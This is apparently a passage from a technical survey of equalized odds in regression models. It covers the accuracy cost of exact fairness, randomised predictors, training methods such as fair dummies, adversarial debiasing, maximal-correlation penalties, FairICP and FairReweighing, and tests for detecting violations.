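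Q(a, y, ŷ) = Q(a′, y, ŷ)

for all groups a and a′, all outcomes y and all predictions ŷ.

This condition shows how demanding equalized odds is, since a single function f has to balance the groups at every outcome. But it only restates equalized odds in terms of the model and the data, so it doesn't by itself prove that no useful model exists.

In the dice example, a model satisfies equalized odds exactly only if it makes the same prediction for everyone. People with A = 2 who make 4 visits all have X = 1, while those with A = 0 have X = 1, 2 or 3. All of these people must therefore get the same prediction. At 5 visits, half of the people with A = 2 have X = 2, but only a quarter of those with A = 0 have X = 4. If either set got a new prediction, different shares of the two groups would receive it, so both sets must get the old one. Repeating this argument up to 9 visits covers everyone.

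Sometimes a prediction rule satisfies equalized odds by coincidence. Tang and Zhang give an example with yes-or-no variables in which predicting "yes" whenever X equals A satisfies it. After they change two of the probabilities, by 0.1 and 0.2, no such rule works.

Equalized odds is easy to satisfy in the special case where X is independent of A given Y, because any model that uses only X then satisfies it. The survey in the two-input example meets this condition, whatever the shape of its noise distribution.

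Features that help cause the outcome usually don't meet this condition. In the dice example, X is unrelated to A in the whole population, but among people with the same number of visits, those with A = 2 tend to have a lower X because A accounts for two of their visits. Some real data may come close to the special case. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, a model of income in the Adult dataset had almost no measured violation when it left out the sensitive attribute.

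### The constant prediction as an upper limit

The most accurate constant prediction is the average outcome. Its MSE is the outcome's variance, so its RMSE is the outcome's standard deviation. The best model that satisfies equalized odds can't do worse than this, which puts an upper limit on the price of exact equalized odds. If the baseline has a given R², the rise in RMSE is at most

1/√(1 − R²) − 1.

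Satisfying equalized odds exactly raises a model's root mean squared error by at most 12% if its R² is 0.2, 41% if it is 0.5 and 124% if it is 0.8. A weak model can lose only a little accuracy because it has little to begin with.

In Xi and Yu's experiments on Communities and Crime, an unconstrained linear model had an MSE of 0.020 and an R² of 0.626. These figures imply an RMSE of about 0.14 and a standard deviation of about 0.23 for the crime rate, which is on a normalised scale. Predicting the average for every community would therefore raise the RMSE by about 64% and satisfy equalized odds exactly. A fairness method that raised the RMSE by more than that would be less accurate than predicting the average.

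### Randomised predictions

A model can sometimes do better than a constant by choosing its predictions partly at random. In the dice example, it could predict 9.14 visits with probability (S − 1)/6 and 6.86 visits otherwise. At each outcome, the average of S is the same in both groups, so the probability of predicting 9.14 is also the same. Since the model makes only two possible predictions, their whole distribution is then the same in both groups, and the rule satisfies equalized odds exactly.

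| Rule in the dice example | Equalized odds | RMSE | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate prediction, X + A + 3.5 | no | 1.71 | – |
| S, rescaled to predict visits | group averages only | 1.77 | 4% |
| Best randomised rule | yes | 2.30 | 35% |
| Random choice of 6.86 or 9.14 | yes | 2.35 | 38% |
| 8 for everyone | yes | 2.61 | 53% |

Matching the averages costs 4%, while matching the whole distributions costs at least 35%.

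If a model adds independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² to its predictions, its MSE rises by σ², because the noise is unrelated to the original errors. Tang and Zhang point out, when discussing their results on crime data, that such noise doesn't make an unfair linear model fair. It spreads out both groups' predictions in the same way, so they remain different. To make the model fair, the randomness has to vary with the features. Under the two-valued rule, a person with S = 1 always gets the lower prediction, while a person with S = 4 has an equal chance of either. This randomness accounts for 0.84 of the rule's MSE of 5.54.

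Tang and Zhang's third theorem shows that, under mild assumptions, there is always a non-trivial randomised predictor that satisfies equalized odds. The theorem applies to continuous variables whose joint distribution is known, and its main assumption is that the features X and the outcome Y are related even after taking the protected attribute A into account. "Non-trivial" means only that the prediction depends on A or X. Such a predictor may be no more accurate than a constant, for example if it depends only on a feature unrelated to the outcome.

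The theorem is also too strong as stated. Suppose people make 0, 1 or 2 visits, and the only feature is a yes-or-no record. The shares with a "yes" at these three levels are 10%, 50% and 90% in one group, and 10%, 20% and 90% in the other. If the record affects the chance of some prediction, that chance changes in equal steps from 0 to 1 to 2 visits in the first group but in unequal steps in the second. The groups then can't match at all three levels, so even a randomised model must ignore the record to satisfy equalized odds. The same can happen with continuous data. The proof fails in such cases because its last step rescales the probabilities separately for each combination of A and X, which can undo the balance between groups.

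Randomisation did help in Tang and Zhang's simulations. They trained neural networks on data from their linear model with non-normal noise, and gave some networks a random number as an extra input. They tested whether the predictions depended on A given Y.

| Noise in the data | MSE, no constraint | MSE, deterministic | MSE, randomised | Runs with no violation detected, deterministic | Runs with no violation detected, randomised |
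|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Laplace (sharply peaked) | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The randomised networks passed the test far more often at the same error, but both kinds of network had roughly four times the RMSE of the unconstrained model. Tang and Zhang don't report the error of a constant prediction, so it is unclear how much useful information remained in the predictions. The randomised networks also passed reliably only when the test set wasn't too large compared with the training set, which suggests they were close to equalized odds but had not reached it.

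### Objections to randomising

Under a randomised rule, two people with identical records can receive different predictions, and so different amounts of care or money. The same person can also receive different predictions on different days, which *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) acknowledges as a practical limitation.

Tang and Zhang describe how people could exploit random decisions. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a bank approves loans above one credit score, refuses them below a lower one, and decides at random in between. An applicant in the middle range could keep asking the bank to rerun the model until it approves the loan. If everyone did this, the lower score would become the only threshold. The rule would then be deterministic and would generally no longer satisfy equalized odds.

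An agency also has a reason to undo the randomness, because averaging many runs lowers the error. In the dice example, averaging the two-valued rule's predictions would cut its MSE from 5.54 to 4.70 but violate equalized odds. The agency could prevent reruns by making one random draw per person and keeping it, but people with identical records would still be treated differently.

A yes-or-no classifier may also randomise at different rates in different groups, in which case members of one group have no access to the odds offered to the other (*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, 2023). Tang and Zhang attribute these problems to equalized odds being a condition on groups. For high-stakes decisions about individuals, they recommend considering finer-grained definitions of fairness.

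### Reported costs are prices of approximate fairness

Later work has not produced a general method for making useful regression models satisfy equalized odds exactly. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) constructs a compressed version of the data that satisfies equalized odds exactly, but only for discrete variables and only in Tang and Zhang's special case, where the features are independent of A given Y. Xi and Yu's method, which gives some training examples more weight than others, needs the same assumption for its guarantee, which covers only the training data. In their tests on real data, the method reduced the measured violation but didn't eliminate it.

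Demographic parity is easier to guarantee than equalized odds. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) studies the most accurate regression models that satisfy demographic parity strictly. An analyst can adjust each group's predictions to a common distribution knowing only the prediction and the group. Equalized odds requires the groups' predictions to have the same distribution at each true outcome, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction.

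The published accuracy losses for equalized odds in regression therefore usually come from models that satisfy it only approximately. Removing the remaining violation can reduce accuracy much more. In the yes-or-no experiments of *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, models of bank customers' choices stayed accurate until the violation was close to zero, then got worse quickly. On Adult and COMPAS, accuracy declined gradually. Tang and Zhang give no lower limit on the violation that a deterministic model must have, and they explain that any such limit would depend on the data.

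Romano and colleagues trained their models of medical use and crime to come closer to equalized odds, so the small increases in error they report do not show how much error would increase if the models satisfied it exactly.

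## How are regression models trained towards equalized odds?

To train a model towards equalized odds, an analyst has to compare predictions across groups for cases with the same outcome, but when the outcome is continuous, almost no two cases have the same one. Suppose the six people in group 0 visit a doctor 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 times, and the four people in group 1 visit 5, 7, 8 and 10 times. No one in group 0 made the same number of visits as anyone in group 1, so the analyst can't compare the two groups' predictions for people with equal use.

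Sorting people into ranges, such as 1–5 and 6–10 visits, doesn't solve the problem, because the groups can still differ within a range. In the lower range, group 0 averages 2.5 visits, while the only member of group 1 makes 5, so even a perfect model would appear to violate equalized odds there. Narrower ranges reduce this error but leave fewer people in each. Xi and Yu add that someone has to choose the boundaries and may have to tune them by hand.

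The methods below use data from people with similar outcomes instead of fixed ranges. Most add a fairness penalty to the training objective, while FairReweighing changes how much each training case counts. All need the sensitive attribute, A, for the training data, but they need it at prediction time only if it is one of the model's features.

### Fair dummies

Romano and colleagues compare two datasets instead of comparing people with equal outcomes. The real dataset, (Ŷ, A, Y), contains each person's prediction, group and outcome. The artificial dataset, (Ŷ, Ã, Y), keeps the predictions and outcomes but replaces each person's group with a fair dummy, Ã, drawn at random from the distribution of A given Y. The draw does not depend on the prediction, so the artificial dataset satisfies equalized odds by construction.

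The model satisfies equalized odds if and only if the artificial and real data have the same distribution. In the artificial data, the probability of prediction ŷ, group a and outcome y is P(ŷ | y) × P(a | y) × P(y). In the real data, it is P(ŷ | a, y) × P(a | y) × P(y). These probabilities are equal for every combination of ŷ, a and y if and only if P(ŷ | a, y) = P(ŷ | y), which is equalized odds.

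To draw a dummy for a two-group attribute, the computer needs the probability of belonging to group 1 at the person's outcome. Bayes' rule gives

P(A = 1 | Y = y) = p(y | 1) P(1) / [p(y | 1) P(1) + p(y | 0) P(0)].

Here p(y | a) is the density of outcome y in group a. Romano and colleagues estimate it with a linear kernel, which counts people with outcomes near y and gives closer ones more weight. With a kernel width of 4 visits, someone whose outcome is d visits from y counts as 1 − d/4, or as 0 if d is 4 or more.

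Take the person who makes 5 visits. In group 0, the people who make 2, 3, 4 and 6 visits count as 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.25. In group 1, those who make 5, 7 and 8 visits count as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. Dividing by the group's size and the kernel width gives densities of 2.25/(6 × 4) = 0.094 and 1.75/(4 × 4) = 0.109. The groups make up 60% and 40% of the ten people, so

P(A = 1 | Y = 5) = (0.109 × 0.4) / (0.109 × 0.4 + 0.094 × 0.6) = 0.44.

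The computer then picks a random number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.31 makes the dummy 1, and a draw of 0.71 makes it 0. For a continuous attribute, Romano and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution of A given Y by quantile regression, which predicts percentiles instead of an average.

Next, Romano and colleagues measure how much the two datasets differ by training a discriminator, a neural network that classifies records as real or artificial. If the datasets have the same distribution, the discriminator can't exceed 50% accuracy on new records.

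In the invented population of twelve people, the most accurate rule predicts 4 visits for people with ambiguous records in group 0 and 6 for those in group 1. Under the real group labels, a light user with a prediction of 6 is always in group 1, but the dummy labels assign two thirds of such people to group 0. The best possible discriminator would correctly classify 61% of records as real or dummy. If the model instead predicts 5 for all ambiguous records, the best possible discriminator is right only half the time.

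The model, f, minimises a weighted sum of prediction error and the difference between the datasets:

(1 − λ) × (1/n) Σ ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)) + λ × D[(Ŷ, A, Y), (Ŷ, Ã, Y)].

For regression, ℓ is the squared error, and n is the number of training cases. D measures the difference between the datasets, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets its importance. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a fresh dummy for every training case.
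2. Adjust the discriminator to classify real and artificial records more accurately.
3. Adjust the predictor to lower its squared error while making the discriminator confuse real records with artificial ones.

This kind of training can be unstable, so Romano and colleagues add a simpler penalty:

λγ × [cov(Ŷ, A) − cov(Ŷ, Ã)]²,

where γ sets its strength. Equalized odds makes the two covariances equal in the population. In the two-input example, their difference is 3w/4, the partial covariance between Ŷ and A given Y. The covariance term can't replace the discriminator, however. In the dice example, the score S = X + A/2 makes the covariances equal but still violates equalized odds.

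The share of the violation that training removes differs from the penalty weight λ. Suppose the agency in the two-input example used only the squared covariance difference as its penalty, with γ = 1. Setting λ to 0.5 would remove 39% of the violation and raise RMSE by 1.3%. A λ of 0.9 would remove 85% and raise RMSE by 5.9%, and a λ of 0.99 would remove 98% and raise RMSE by 7.8%. With a discriminator, the effect of λ also depends on the outcome's units, because multiplying all outcomes and predictions by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but does not make the datasets easier to tell apart.

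Including the sensitive attribute as a feature can reduce the accuracy a regression model loses when trained towards equalized odds. Romano and colleagues simulated two groups whose outcomes depend on the same two features but with the weights reversed. Without the attribute as a feature, their method raised a neural network's RMSE by 18%, from 1.098 to 1.297. With it, RMSE rose by 3.5%, from 1.025 to 1.061. The fair model with the attribute was more accurate than the unconstrained model without it.

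The method takes a lot of tuning. For regression, Romano and colleagues list settings for λ, γ and the length of training that allow 540 combinations. They selected settings partly by hand, using ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest. This took so much computing that they did it only once for each method, on the entire dataset. The test data therefore influenced the settings, which they acknowledge makes their results somewhat optimistic. They also knew of no way to certify that a trained regression model satisfies equalized odds, or to put a precise bound on how far it falls short.

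### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing does not require dummies. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a predictor together with an adversary, a second network that predicts the sensitive attribute A. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the prediction Ŷ. For equalized odds, it also receives the true outcome Y, so Ŷ helps it only if Ŷ contains information about A that Y doesn't.

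In the population of twelve, a third of the light users belong to group 1, so an adversary given only Y has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about a light user's group. If it is also given the predictions of the most accurate rule, the average uncertainty falls to 0.46 bits, because predictions of 4 and 6 reveal the group. Under the rule that predicts 5 for ambiguous records, the uncertainty stays at 0.92 bits.

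Training uses gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the model's weights increases that loss fastest. Write L_P for the predictor's loss and L_A for the adversary's. At each step, the adversary's own weights change to reduce L_A, while the predictor's weights move a small distance against

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A,

where proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A, and α sets the strength of the fairness term.

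Suppose a predictor has two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 4), ∇L_A = (2, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection, the expression is (3, 4) − (1, 0) = (2, 4). A step against it lowers the first weight, which makes the group easier to predict. Subtracting the projection, (3, 0), changes the expression to (−1, 4). A step against this raises the first weight and lowers the second, which makes the group harder to predict and still reduces prediction error.

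Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor satisfies equalized odds if even the most accurate possible adversary does no better with Ŷ as an input than without it. They also prove that training reaches a point where Ŷ doesn't help the adversary, assuming that training converges and that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that most neural networks don't meet these conditions, and that convergence is hard to achieve in practice.

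The type of adversary also affects which violations training can remove. Zhang and colleagues note that a linear adversary trained by least squares removes only the linear relationship between Ŷ and A given Y. It would miss the violation in the score S from the dice example. With a continuous attribute, even a very flexible adversary can miss violations if it minimises squared error, because it learns only the average of A for each combination of Ŷ and Y. It cannot detect predictions that reveal how spread out A is but not its average. A fair-dummies discriminator could detect them because it compares whole distributions.

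Zhang and colleagues designed the method for both regression and classification. They tested equalized odds on yes-or-no predictions of income, and the groups' error rates came within 1% of each other. Romano and colleagues later applied the method to medical use and crime. They first trained the predictor and adversary separately, as Zhang and colleagues had suggested, and then in alternation.

### Penalising the maximal correlation

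Methods that compare groups don't easily handle a continuous attribute, such as the percentage of a community's residents who are Black. For the crime data, Romano and colleagues split communities at 10%, which gives 784 communities above the threshold and 1,210 others. This groups a community at 11% with one at 90% but separates it from one at 9%. *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) avoids thresholds by penalising a correlation between the prediction and the attribute itself.

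Ordinary correlation would miss many violations, because it detects only linear relationships. If U is uniform between −1 and 1 and V = U², then U determines V, yet their correlation is zero. Mary and colleagues use the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation instead. It is the highest correlation that any transformations of the two variables can achieve:

HGR(U, V) = sup corr(f(U), g(V)),

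where f and g range over all functions with finite, non-zero variance. In the example, f(U) = U² and g(V) = V give a correlation of 1. The coefficient is 0 only if the variables are independent. For equalized odds, it must be 0 between Ŷ and A at each value of Y.

In the population of twelve, the most accurate rule predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4 visits for the light users in group 0, and 2 and 6 for those in group 1. Among these six people, the ordinary correlation between prediction and group is 0.32. The maximal correlation is 0.71, reached by replacing the predictions 2, 4 and 6 with the scores 0, −1 and 2. A prediction of 4 gets a negative score because it means the person is in group 0, a 6 gets a positive score because it means group 1, and a 2 gets zero because it doesn't change the odds of being in either group.

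Estimating the coefficient from data requires some smoothing. If no two people in a sample have the same prediction, a function can map each prediction to that person's group, and the correlation is 1 whatever the true relationship. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, explain that Mary and colleagues estimate densities with a Gaussian kernel and penalise an upper limit on the squared coefficient:

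HGR(U, V)² ≤ χ² = ∫∫ p(u, v)² / [p(u) p(v)] du dv − 1.

Mary and colleagues compute the penalty on mini-batches, small random subsets of the training data, so it works with large neural networks.

χ² equals the squared maximal correlation when there are two groups, but it can be much larger when the attribute is continuous. For jointly normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, the squared maximal correlation is 0.25 and χ² is 0.33. At a correlation of 0.9, the squared maximal correlation is 0.81 and χ² is 4.26. Grari and colleagues warn that using χ² as such a loose upper limit can penalise some useful models too heavily. They also doubt that a standard rule for setting the kernel's width suits all kinds of data. They replace the kernel with two neural networks that search for the transformations f and g during training.

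But Grari and colleagues apply their method to demographic parity and to "equalized residuals", which differs from equalized odds in requiring the error Y − Ŷ to be independent of A. In the two-input example, the unconstrained model has equalized residuals but violates equalized odds. The best fair model satisfies equalized odds but underestimates use where A is high, so its errors depend on A. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) derives maximal-correlation penalties for both demographic parity and separation, which is another name for equalized odds.

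### FairICP: several attributes at once

Fair dummies become hard to draw when there are several sensitive attributes. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 combinations, and drawing the dummies requires the probability of each combination at every outcome. With continuous attributes, it requires estimating a density in several dimensions. *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation* (Lai and Guan, 2024), published in 2025 as *FairICP*, presents a method that avoids this step.

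Training a model to satisfy equalized odds for each attribute separately doesn't guarantee equalized odds for the attributes together. For example, a model might give higher predictions to Black women and white men than to Black men and white women with the same outcomes. Among people with the same outcome, its predictions could then be unrelated to race alone and to sex alone, but still depend on the two together.

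FairICP creates its artificial dataset by shuffling the real attributes among people. Each person's attributes move as a unit, so every combination occurs exactly as often as before. The shuffle must also preserve the relationship between A and Y, so some rearrangements have to be more likely than others. Lai and Guan set these probabilities by modelling Y given A, which is an ordinary regression problem because Y is a single number. For a rearrangement π,

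P(π) ∝ q(Y₁′ | A₁) × q(Y₂′ | A₂) × … × q(Yₙ′ | Aₙ),

where q is the estimated density of Y given A, and Yᵢ′ is the outcome of the person who receives Aᵢ. Bayes' rule shows that modelling A given Y would lead to the same probabilities. The two versions differ only by the overall frequencies of the outcomes and attributes, which shuffling doesn't change.

Ten people can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways, so the computer doesn't list them all. It repeatedly pairs people at random and decides whether each pair should swap attributes. For the people who make 5 visits (group 1) and 9 visits (group 0), the kernel densities give odds of

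[q(9 | 1) × q(5 | 0)] / [q(5 | 1) × q(9 | 0)] = (0.125 × 0.094) / (0.109 × 0.052) = 2.06,

or a 67% chance of swapping. A swap is likely because heavy use is more common in group 1. For the people who make 2 visits (group 0) and 10 visits (group 1), the chance is only 3%, because a swap would create an unlikely combination.

The rest of the training resembles that of the fair dummies method. A discriminator learns to distinguish the real data from the shuffled data, and a weight, μ, balances the discriminator's success against prediction error.

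Lai and Guan used simulations to test whether modelling Y given A helps. They compared FairICP with an otherwise identical method that models A given Y, using samples of 200 and up to 110 sensitive attributes. As the number of attributes grew, FairICP's swap probabilities stayed much closer than the other method's to those from the true distribution. In a separate simulation, they trained linear models on 500 cases with up to 11 attributes. FairICP balanced error and fairness nearly as well as a version given the true distribution, and its advantage over fair dummies grew with the number of attributes. In both simulations, the average of Y depended linearly on A, which may have made Y easier to model than it would be in real data.

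The theory is slightly weaker than for fair dummies. If the model satisfies equalized odds and q is correct, the real and shuffled datasets have the same distribution. In the 2024 version, the converse, that matching distributions imply equalized odds, holds only in the limit of a large sample. The theorem in the 2025 version omits the converse.

### FairReweighing: weights instead of a penalty

Xi and Yu change the training data instead of the objective. Their method, FairReweighing, gives each training case the weight

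W(a, y) = p(a) × p(y) / p(a, y).

Each training example's weight is how common its combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Combinations that are rarer than expected therefore count for more, and those that are more common than expected count for less. An ordinary regression then minimises the weighted squared error.

The person in group 0 who makes 9 visits has an unusual combination of group and number of visits. With the same kernel as before, p(a) = 0.6, p(y) = 0.0813 and p(a, y) = 0.0313, so the weight is 0.6 × 0.0813 / 0.0313 = 1.56. The weight also equals p(a)/p(a | y), and fair dummies use the same p(a | y).

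| Visits | Group | Estimated chance of group 1 at this outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 8% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0 | 13% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 44% | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 1.20 |
| 7 | 1 | 63% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1 | 67% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0 | 62% | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1 | 70% | 0.57 |

Weighting reduces the gap between the groups' average visits from 3.3 to 2.0. It can't close the gap, because group 1 has nobody with fewer than 5 visits to give extra weight to. The method works better when both groups have people across the whole range of outcomes.

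Xi and Yu prove that a model trained this way satisfies equalized odds on its training data if X is independent of A given Y. Under this assumption, weighting also removes any relationship between A and X. A then contains no information about Y in the weighted data, so the model learns not to use it. But an analyst who trusts the assumption could get the same guarantee without weights by leaving A out of the model.

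The two-input example meets the assumption. Weighting makes A and Y independent, and the regression then has a coefficient of 0 for A and 1/2 for the survey. The resulting model is the most accurate one that satisfies equalized odds.

FairReweighing's assumption fails if the survey overstates use by 0.5A. If the model has A as an input, the weighted regression still satisfies equalized odds because it learns to subtract 0.5A from the survey. Without A, it removes only about 2% of the violation, because its coefficient on the survey is 0.444, close to the 0.455 in an unweighted regression.

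In practice, Xi and Yu estimate the densities by counting neighbours within a fixed radius or by using a Gaussian kernel, and choose the radius or kernel width by cross-validation. They tested both methods on simulated data about how high people can jump, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The estimated densities had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. The unweighted model scored 1.58 on a measure of equalized odds violation where 1 is ideal. Weights based on the true densities reduced this to 1.03, and weights based on the estimated densities reduced it to between 1.06 and 1.08. The MSE stayed between 0.019 and 0.020 with and without weights.

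### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the analyst must estimate | Main settings | Control over the trade-off | Theoretical guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair dummies | A given Y | λ, γ, length of training | λ | Equalized odds if the real and artificial data match |
| Adversarial debiasing | Nothing in advance | α, design of the adversary, length of training | α | Equalized odds if the best possible adversary gains nothing from Ŷ |
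| Maximal correlation | Densities of Ŷ and A, at each Y | Penalty weight, kernel width, batch size | Penalty weight | Equalized odds if the coefficient is 0 at every outcome |
| FairICP | Y given A | μ, density model, length of training | μ | Equalized odds if the real and shuffled data match, in large samples |
| FairReweighing | A and Y together | Kernel width or radius | None | Equalized odds on the training data if X is independent of A given Y |

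The guarantees for the penalty methods hold only if training brings the penalty to zero, and none of them ensures that it will. FairReweighing's guarantee instead depends on an assumption about the data, which features such as unemployment or health often violate.

FairReweighing is the easiest method to try because it needs only one ordinary training run and works with any model that accepts weighted cases. It has no setting to balance accuracy against equalized odds. Xi and Yu present this as an advantage, and it does save tuning, but an agency that finds the loss of accuracy too large or the remaining violation too serious has nothing to adjust. With a penalty method, the agency can train models at several penalty weights and choose among them, if it has enough computing power. Lai and Guan report that FairICP takes about as long to run as fair dummies and slightly longer than the maximal-correlation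 method.

FairICP has the best evidence for handling several attributes at once. Mary and colleagues' penalty handles only one at a time, so Lai and Guan averaged the coefficients across attributes when they compared it with FairICP. Averaging can miss violations that involve a combination of attributes. FairReweighing also accepts several attributes, but it has to estimate their joint density with the outcome, a kind of estimation that FairICP avoids.

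There is less evidence on how the two 2025 methods, FairICP and FairReweighing, compare. Lai and Guan tested FairICP against fair dummies and the maximal-correlation penalty, but not against FairReweighing. Xi and Yu tested FairReweighing against three regression methods designed for other fairness conditions. They call FairReweighing the first method designed specifically for separation (equalized odds) in regression, although fair dummies and the maximal-correlation penalty already targeted equalized odds with continuous outcomes.

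## How is a violation of equalized odds detected and measured?

A rise in RMSE is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model reduced the equalized odds violation. To measure that reduction, an analyst needs the predictions, outcomes and sensitive attributes of cases not used in training. A hypothesis test on these data shows how strong the evidence of a violation is, and a measure of dependence estimates its size.

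### The fair-dummies test

Romano and colleagues introduced what they describe as the first formal test of equalized odds. It reuses the fair dummies from their training method, which are artificial copies of A drawn at random given Y alone, but it works on any fixed model, however an analyst trained it. The test has four steps:

1. Divide the test cases into two parts.
2. On the first part, train an auxiliary model to predict Ŷ from A and Y.
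3. On the second part, compute the auxiliary model's mean squared error, t*, using the true attributes.
4. Replace the true attributes with dummies and compute the error again. Repeat this with K fresh sets of dummies to get the errors t₁ to t_K.

If the model under test satisfies equalized odds, A contains no information about Ŷ that Y lacks. The true attributes then behave like one more set of dummies, and t* is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of the K + 1 errors. If the model violates equalized odds, the auxiliary model usually predicts better with the true attributes, so t* falls near the bottom. The p-value is the share of the K + 1 errors that are no higher than t*, counting t* itself:

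p = (1 + number of dummy sets with tₖ ≤ t*) / (K + 1).

Suppose an analyst draws 999 sets of dummies, and 11 of them give an error no higher than t*. The p-value is then 12/1000 = 0.012, and a model that satisfied equalized odds would produce a value this low at most 1.2% of the time. If every set of dummies gives a higher error than the true attributes, the p-value is 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 sets.

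The unconstrained model in the two-input example would get this lowest value. It predicts (2/7)A + (3/7)X1, so the best auxiliary model predicts (2/7)A + (3/7)Y. The only error comes from the survey noise, and the mean squared error is (3/7)² = 0.184. Using dummies adds (2/7)² times the average squared difference between a district's A and its dummy. That average is 1.5, so the error rises to 0.306. In a test set of a few hundred districts, practically no set of dummies would bring it down to 0.184.

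In Romano and colleagues' simulation of a single linear equation for two groups, the p-value was 0.001 for the unconstrained model and 0.476 for the model trained towards equalized odds.

Romano and colleagues explain why simpler tests don't suit this task. Standard tests for categorical data work well at realistic sample sizes only when there are very few categories. An analyst could fit a linear model of Ŷ on Y and A, but the resulting test is valid only if the relationship between Ŷ and Y is linear.

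### Why a high p-value doesn't show fairness

When a model satisfies equalized odds exactly, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a p-value of 0.9 is no better than one of 0.3. In another of Romano and colleagues' simulations, a fairness-trained network that used A as a feature had a p-value of 0.402, and one that didn't had a p-value of 0.629. Neither p-value is evidence of a violation, and the difference between them doesn't show that the second network is fairer.

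The p-value also depends on the number of test cases. The table shows typical p-values for models in the two-input example that keep different amounts of A's weight. The test sets have 400 and 3,100 districts, close to the numbers of cases Romano and colleagues used to compute p-values for crime and medical use. The squared partial correlation measures how strongly Ŷ and A are related once Y is known. The p-values assume 999 sets of dummies and a perfectly trained auxiliary model, so p-values in practice would tend to be higher.

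| Share of A's weight removed | Rise in RMSE | Squared partial correlation | Typical p-value, 400 districts | Typical p-value, 3,100 districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 2.1% | 0.066 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 75% | 4.6% | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 6.5% | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| 100% | 8.0% | 0 | anywhere from 0 to 1 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |

Removing half of A's weight changes the violation a lot but doesn't change the p-value. When 90% of the weight is removed, the violation is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level with 400 districts, but it is with 3,100. An analyst could therefore make a model look fair by testing it on less data.

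The test misses some violations however large the sample. The auxiliary model minimises squared error, so it estimates the average prediction for each combination of A and Y. In the dice example, the score S = X + A/2 differs between the groups only in its spread at a given number of visits. The best auxiliary model therefore does not depend on A, and replacing A with dummies leaves its error unchanged. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that their test may miss violations, but the ranking argument holds for any test statistic, so an analyst who suspects unequal spreads can choose one that is sensitive to them.

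A low p-value can mislead too. The test's guarantee holds only if the cases are independent, and neighbouring communities or members of the same household may not be. The dummies must also be drawn from the correct distribution of A given Y, which the analyst has to estimate. Romano and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where the dummies are drawn without regard to Y, the procedure tests demographic parity instead. A model could then fail simply because outcomes differ between groups.

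Another reason for caution about the p-values in their experiments on real data is that they chose their models' settings partly by whether the models passed this same test.

### The separation ratio and conditional mutual information

*Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* proposes two ways to measure the size of a violation when groups are categorical. Both compare a classifier that predicts a person's group from the true outcome Y alone with one that also uses the model's prediction Ŷ. If equalized odds holds, adding Ŷ doesn't improve the prediction of group.

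The separation ratio applies to two groups and divides the density of a prediction in one group by its density in the other, at the same outcome. Bayes' rule turns this into probabilities that the classifiers can estimate:

r = [P(A = 1 | Y, Ŷ) / P(A = 0 | Y, Ŷ)] × [P(A = 0 | Y) / P(A = 1 | Y)].

The measure is the average of r over all cases, and a fair model scores 1. Suppose group 1 makes up half the people with a certain outcome, but three quarters of those with a high prediction and a quarter of those with a low one. Then r is 3 for high predictions and 1/3 for low ones. If the two predictions are equally common, the average is 1.67.

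Conditional mutual information averages a logarithm instead:

I(Ŷ; A | Y) = average of log [P(aᵢ | yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / P(aᵢ | yᵢ)],

where aᵢ is the group to which person i actually belongs. Dividing by H(A | Y), the uncertainty about a person's group when only Y is known, gives a score between 0 and 1. It is the share of that uncertainty that the predictions remove. In the example with high and low predictions, the score is 0.19. In the population of twelve, the most accurate rule scores 0.5, because its predictions halve the uncertainty about group.

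Unlike the auxiliary model in the fair-dummies test, these measures respond to differences in spread. The paper simulated 1,000 cases in which only the spread of the predictions differed between groups. The separation ratio was 1.73 and the normalised mutual information 0.32, compared with 1.02 and −0.006 for a fair model. (The true value can't be negative, so the minus sign reflects estimation error.)

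The separation ratio r has an awkward scale because it is infinite if a prediction never occurs in the group whose density is the denominator. At 4 visits in the dice example, the score S can be 1, 2 or 3 in one group but only 2 in the other. The average ratio is 1.5 with the first group in the denominator and infinite with the second group in the denominator.

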